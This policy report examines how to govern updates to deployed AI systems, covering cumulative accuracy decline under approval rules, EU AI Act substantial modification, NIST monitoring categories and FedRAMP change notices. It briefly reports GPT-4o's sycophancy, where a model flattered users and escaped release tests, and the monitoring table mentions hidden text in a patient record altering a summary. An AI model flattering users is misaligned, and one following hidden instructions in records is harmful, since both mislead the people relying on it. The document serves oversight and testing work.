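A plan can permit many updates, so the choice of which version to compare them with matters a great deal. Say each release may be up to 2 points less accurate than the last. A system that starts at 90% can fall to 88%, then to 86%, and after five releases it can be at 80%, although every release followed the rule. With a_0 for the original accuracy and δ for the permitted loss, the lowest accuracy allowed after n releases is

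$$a_0 - n\delta \;\;\text{(compared with the last release)}, \qquad a_0 - \delta \;\;\text{(compared with the original)}$$

Comparing every release with the original would stop the fall at 88%. Researchers call the gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

A loss of 10 points is the worst case. A non-inferiority test with a 95% interval would pass a release that is really 2 points worse only about one time in 40. But a release that is 1 point worse will usually pass if the test is large enough, and ten such releases would also lose 10 points in total. The hospital that accepted a new version after ruling out a rise of 0.5 false claims per summary has the same problem, because five such updates could together add as many as 2.5 false claims per summary.

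Feng and colleagues simulated the decline with a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. A version was acceptable if it was better than the comparison version on sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other. In one scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures swapping each time. A program that starts at 80% on both goes to 77.5% and 81.25%, then to 78.75% on both. Each new version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but the second is worse than the original on both measures.

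In another scenario, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between worsening and improving. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Approval rule | Updates approved, steady decline | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 1.2 | 77.9% | 74.9% |
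| Compare with every approved version | 1.0 | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the proposed versions got steadily worse, comparing each with the last approved version led to a 7-point loss of sensitivity. Comparing each with the original almost prevented this loss. But when the proposed versions rose and fell in quality, comparison with the original let the manufacturer discard earlier improvements, because a poor new version could still beat a weak original. The final version was better than the original but 5 points worse than under the other two comparison rules. For example, if a system improves from 90% to 95%, a rule that allows a 2-point loss from the original would let it fall to 88%.

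The last rule in the table did well in both scenarios. It also keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 over any 15 periods. Each test uses part of an allowance for errors, and that part becomes available again after 15 periods. A variant that increased the allowance whenever a version proved to be a real improvement gave almost the same results here.

These guarantees assume that patients and data stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated proposals that were worse on average but better at certain times. The strict rule approved some of them, and final sensitivity was 63.3%, against 77.3% for the original. The simulation happened to end at a bad time for the approved versions, but the average loss over the whole period was about 2.5 points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules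 for this kind of shifting data.

The simulations cover simple classifiers and deliberately difficult manufacturers, so they don't show how often real devices decline. A well-meaning manufacturer could still cause such a decline, for example by simplifying its software to need fewer measurements. A change-control plan should therefore require comparison with all earlier approved versions, or at least with the original and the best one. Customers of rented models who stored the old versions' answers can still make this comparison after the vendor retires those versions, but only on the questions they asked at the time.

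### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment is not substantial, even in a system that keeps learning.

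CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. (CERRE is a research centre on regulation, and the paper's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) If the retailer starts using the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of applicants' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification, though smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer may also become the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties.

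| Change | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for all its jobs | It affects more people, but the software is the same |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | The risk can change without new code or training data |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy changes significantly, but the vendor may have planned for this |

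The last row is the usual situation with rented AI. The answer depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment, and CERRE points out that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment's scope. A sentence such as "we may replace the language model with a newer one" would cover almost any change. In the US, an FDA reviewer can object to a plan that vague. The AI Act lets providers of recruitment software carry out the assessment themselves, so an outsider may not see the plan until something has gone wrong. The Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. They would be more useful if they required vendors planning to replace a model to specify a test, a limit on losses and a version to compare with.

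The same guidelines could address cumulative decline. The Act treats the first assessment as the reference point, which in principle prevents a provider from comparing each change only with the previous version. But planned changes do not count as substantial. If a provider planned to retrain the model every year, and each round made the software 1 percentage point less likely to shortlist qualified older applicants, the drop would reach 5 points after five years, even though no single change clearly required a new assessment.

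An update to one system can also cause trouble in another that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarms on the ward, with more sensitive alarms for high-risk patients. Suppose an update makes the first program more accurate for older patients, and it now labels 15% of patients as high-risk instead of 20%. Out of every 1,000 patients, 50 fewer get the sensitive alarms. Some of them may never have needed those alarms, but nobody has tested the alarm program with the new estimates. The update followed an approved plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification of the first program, and the second program hasn't been modified. The hospital should test the two together after any update to either.

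General-purpose assistants don't fit the rules well. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a rented chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot has had no initial assessment for that purpose, and CERRE notes that this leaves no baseline for judging later changes. The company has to notice when a change to the chatbot affects its own compliance. How the rules apply is less clear if personnel staff only use the chatbot to summarise CVs, or if an agent starts comparing candidates without being assigned that task.

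The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's life and checking that it still complies. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, draft guidance explains how to judge whether the AI system caused an incident and when a provider counts as being aware of it. Incident reports are a poor way to find a gradual decline, because a fall of 1 point a year may never produce an event that anyone recognises as an incident. Regular performance data are more likely to reveal it.

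### When the European rules apply

Most of these duties have not begun. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amendment published in July 2026, came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
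| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, and enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The duties on substantial modification and monitoring apply to high-risk systems, so they will take effect on the last two dates. A vendor that replaces the language model in recruitment software in December 2026 does not yet need a new assessment under the Act.

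One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the rest were still in development. Until they appear, providers have to work out for themselves how to show that an updated system still meets the requirements.

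### What to monitor, and how often

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six kinds. The hospital examples in the table do not come from the NIST report.

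| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example: a hospital's AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the summaries still list allergies? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Do summaries arrive on time at busy hours? |
| Human factors | Is it clear to its users, and of high quality? | Do doctors notice mistakes in the summaries? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can hidden text in a record alter a summary? |
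| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does a new feature send patient data somewhere it shouldn't? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do doctors in many hospitals lose practice at reading records? |

A vendor's update can affect all six, but regression suites and tests of an endpoint's outputs mostly check functionality. An update that makes summaries more fluent, for example, could leave their accuracy unchanged but make doctors less likely to check them. A customer would find this out only by watching how doctors use the summaries.

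Rao and colleagues report problems that practitioners described, but don't set a standard. Participants found "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" difficult because, before using new features, a customer has to check that they comply with its policies and that it can monitor them. Participants also complained about the lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods. Deployers often can't see inside the systems they are supposed to monitor, and logs that would help may contain private data.

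NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, lists detecting drift and falling performance among the barriers. It also lists two open questions, how often to monitor and whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk. The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed in 2022 also found it hard to decide when to reassess a system.

A simple model shows why one schedule can't suit everyone. Let a test cost C, let harmful changes arrive at random at an average rate λ per day, and let each one do harm worth H per day until the next test finds it. With k days between tests, a fault goes unnoticed for k/2 days on average. The expected daily cost is C/k for tests plus λHk/2 for harm, and it is lowest when

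$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda H}}$$

If a test costs $160, a harmful change arrives once every five years on average, and each one does $1,000 of harm a day, the best interval between tests is about 24 days. If harmful changes are four times as frequent, the best interval is about 12 days. A hospital can estimate the cost of a test fairly well and can at least argue about the cost of harm, but the rate of harmful changes is the hardest number to find. This calculation assumes that a test catches every fault, so a customer whose test misses some faults would need to run it more often.

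### Notice instead of permission

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of cloud services, including AI services, that US federal agencies use. Under its older process, a provider had to ask permission before making a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argues that this requirement encouraged companies to build separate versions of their services for the government. FedRAMP now lets providers notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission. It wanted a majority of providers on its traditional certification track to adopt the new process by the end of 2026.

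FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the current rules. Providers have been able to follow them since 4 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, providers must follow them to keep an existing certification, with a grace period that ends on 1 June 2027 for the traditional track.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements to code | Give no formal notice |
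| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, without exposing federal data to a new service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses federal data in a new way, such as for training | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the change |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Get a new assessment |

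Providers may make emergency changes without advance notice but must supply the documents afterwards. They must also keep a year of notices available in machine-readable form, so an agency could automatically start a regression test whenever a notice appears. FedRAMP can still require a provider to get changes approved in advance as part of a formal plan to correct problems.

These notices are more useful for keeping a security review current than an AI evaluation. FedRAMP defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. An update that makes a model flatter its users or misread fare rules might not count. Even if a new model counts, it may be an adaptive change, so the agency could hear about it two weeks after it goes into use. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which lasted about five days, could start and end before the notice was due.

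The advance notice for transformative changes is 30 business days, or about six weeks. That is enough time to test a new version and perhaps rewrite some prompts, but the hospital that switched models needed 56 days. An agency that depends on particular behaviour should therefore ask for earlier notice in its contract.

### Repeated approval or advance permission

A full review of every release would be too slow to keep up with AI development. If a manufacturer had applied for approval of a device based on Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day Google released the model, a 90-day review would have ended on 17 August. By then Google had released two successors. A manufacturer that had to start again for each new model would always sell an outdated one, and it might put off fixing faults to avoid another review.

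The simulations by Feng and colleagues give some idea of how much sensitivity is lost when approval rules are cautious. In one scenario, the manufacturer kept proposing much better versions. The table gives each rule's average sensitivity over the whole period, so slow approval lowers a rule's score.

| Approval rule | Average sensitivity when versions improve quickly |
|---|---|
| Keep the original | 68.2% |
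| Compare with every approved version | 75.3% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 77.1% |
| Approve everything | 79.0% |

The strict rule lost less than 4 points compared with approving everything, while keeping the original lost nearly 11. But when the proposals got steadily worse, approving everything always ended with a program no better than guessing. Given these results, strict advance permission seems a better default than a permanent freeze or free updates. How well it works depends on the quality of the tests in the plan, and these simulations assume that the tests measure everything that matters.

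A change-control plan fixes its tests in advance, but tests for a language model rarely cover every problem an update could cause. GPT-4o's sycophancy reached the public because no test in OpenAI's release process measured it. Anthropic's capability-based trigger for extra risk analyses has a similar gap. A plan for a system built on a language model should therefore let the manufacturer's testers stop an update because of a problem that none of the listed tests covers. It should also require the manufacturer to add a test for that problem before trying to release the update again.

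Feng and colleagues found that their strict rules could not control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts fully review the device every couple of years and that the manufacturer use automatic rules in between. Two years may be too long for a device built on a rented model, since the vendor could release many versions of the model and retire it in that time. A regulator could instead require a full review after a set number of model replacements, or sooner if the total loss since the original approval reaches a fixed limit.
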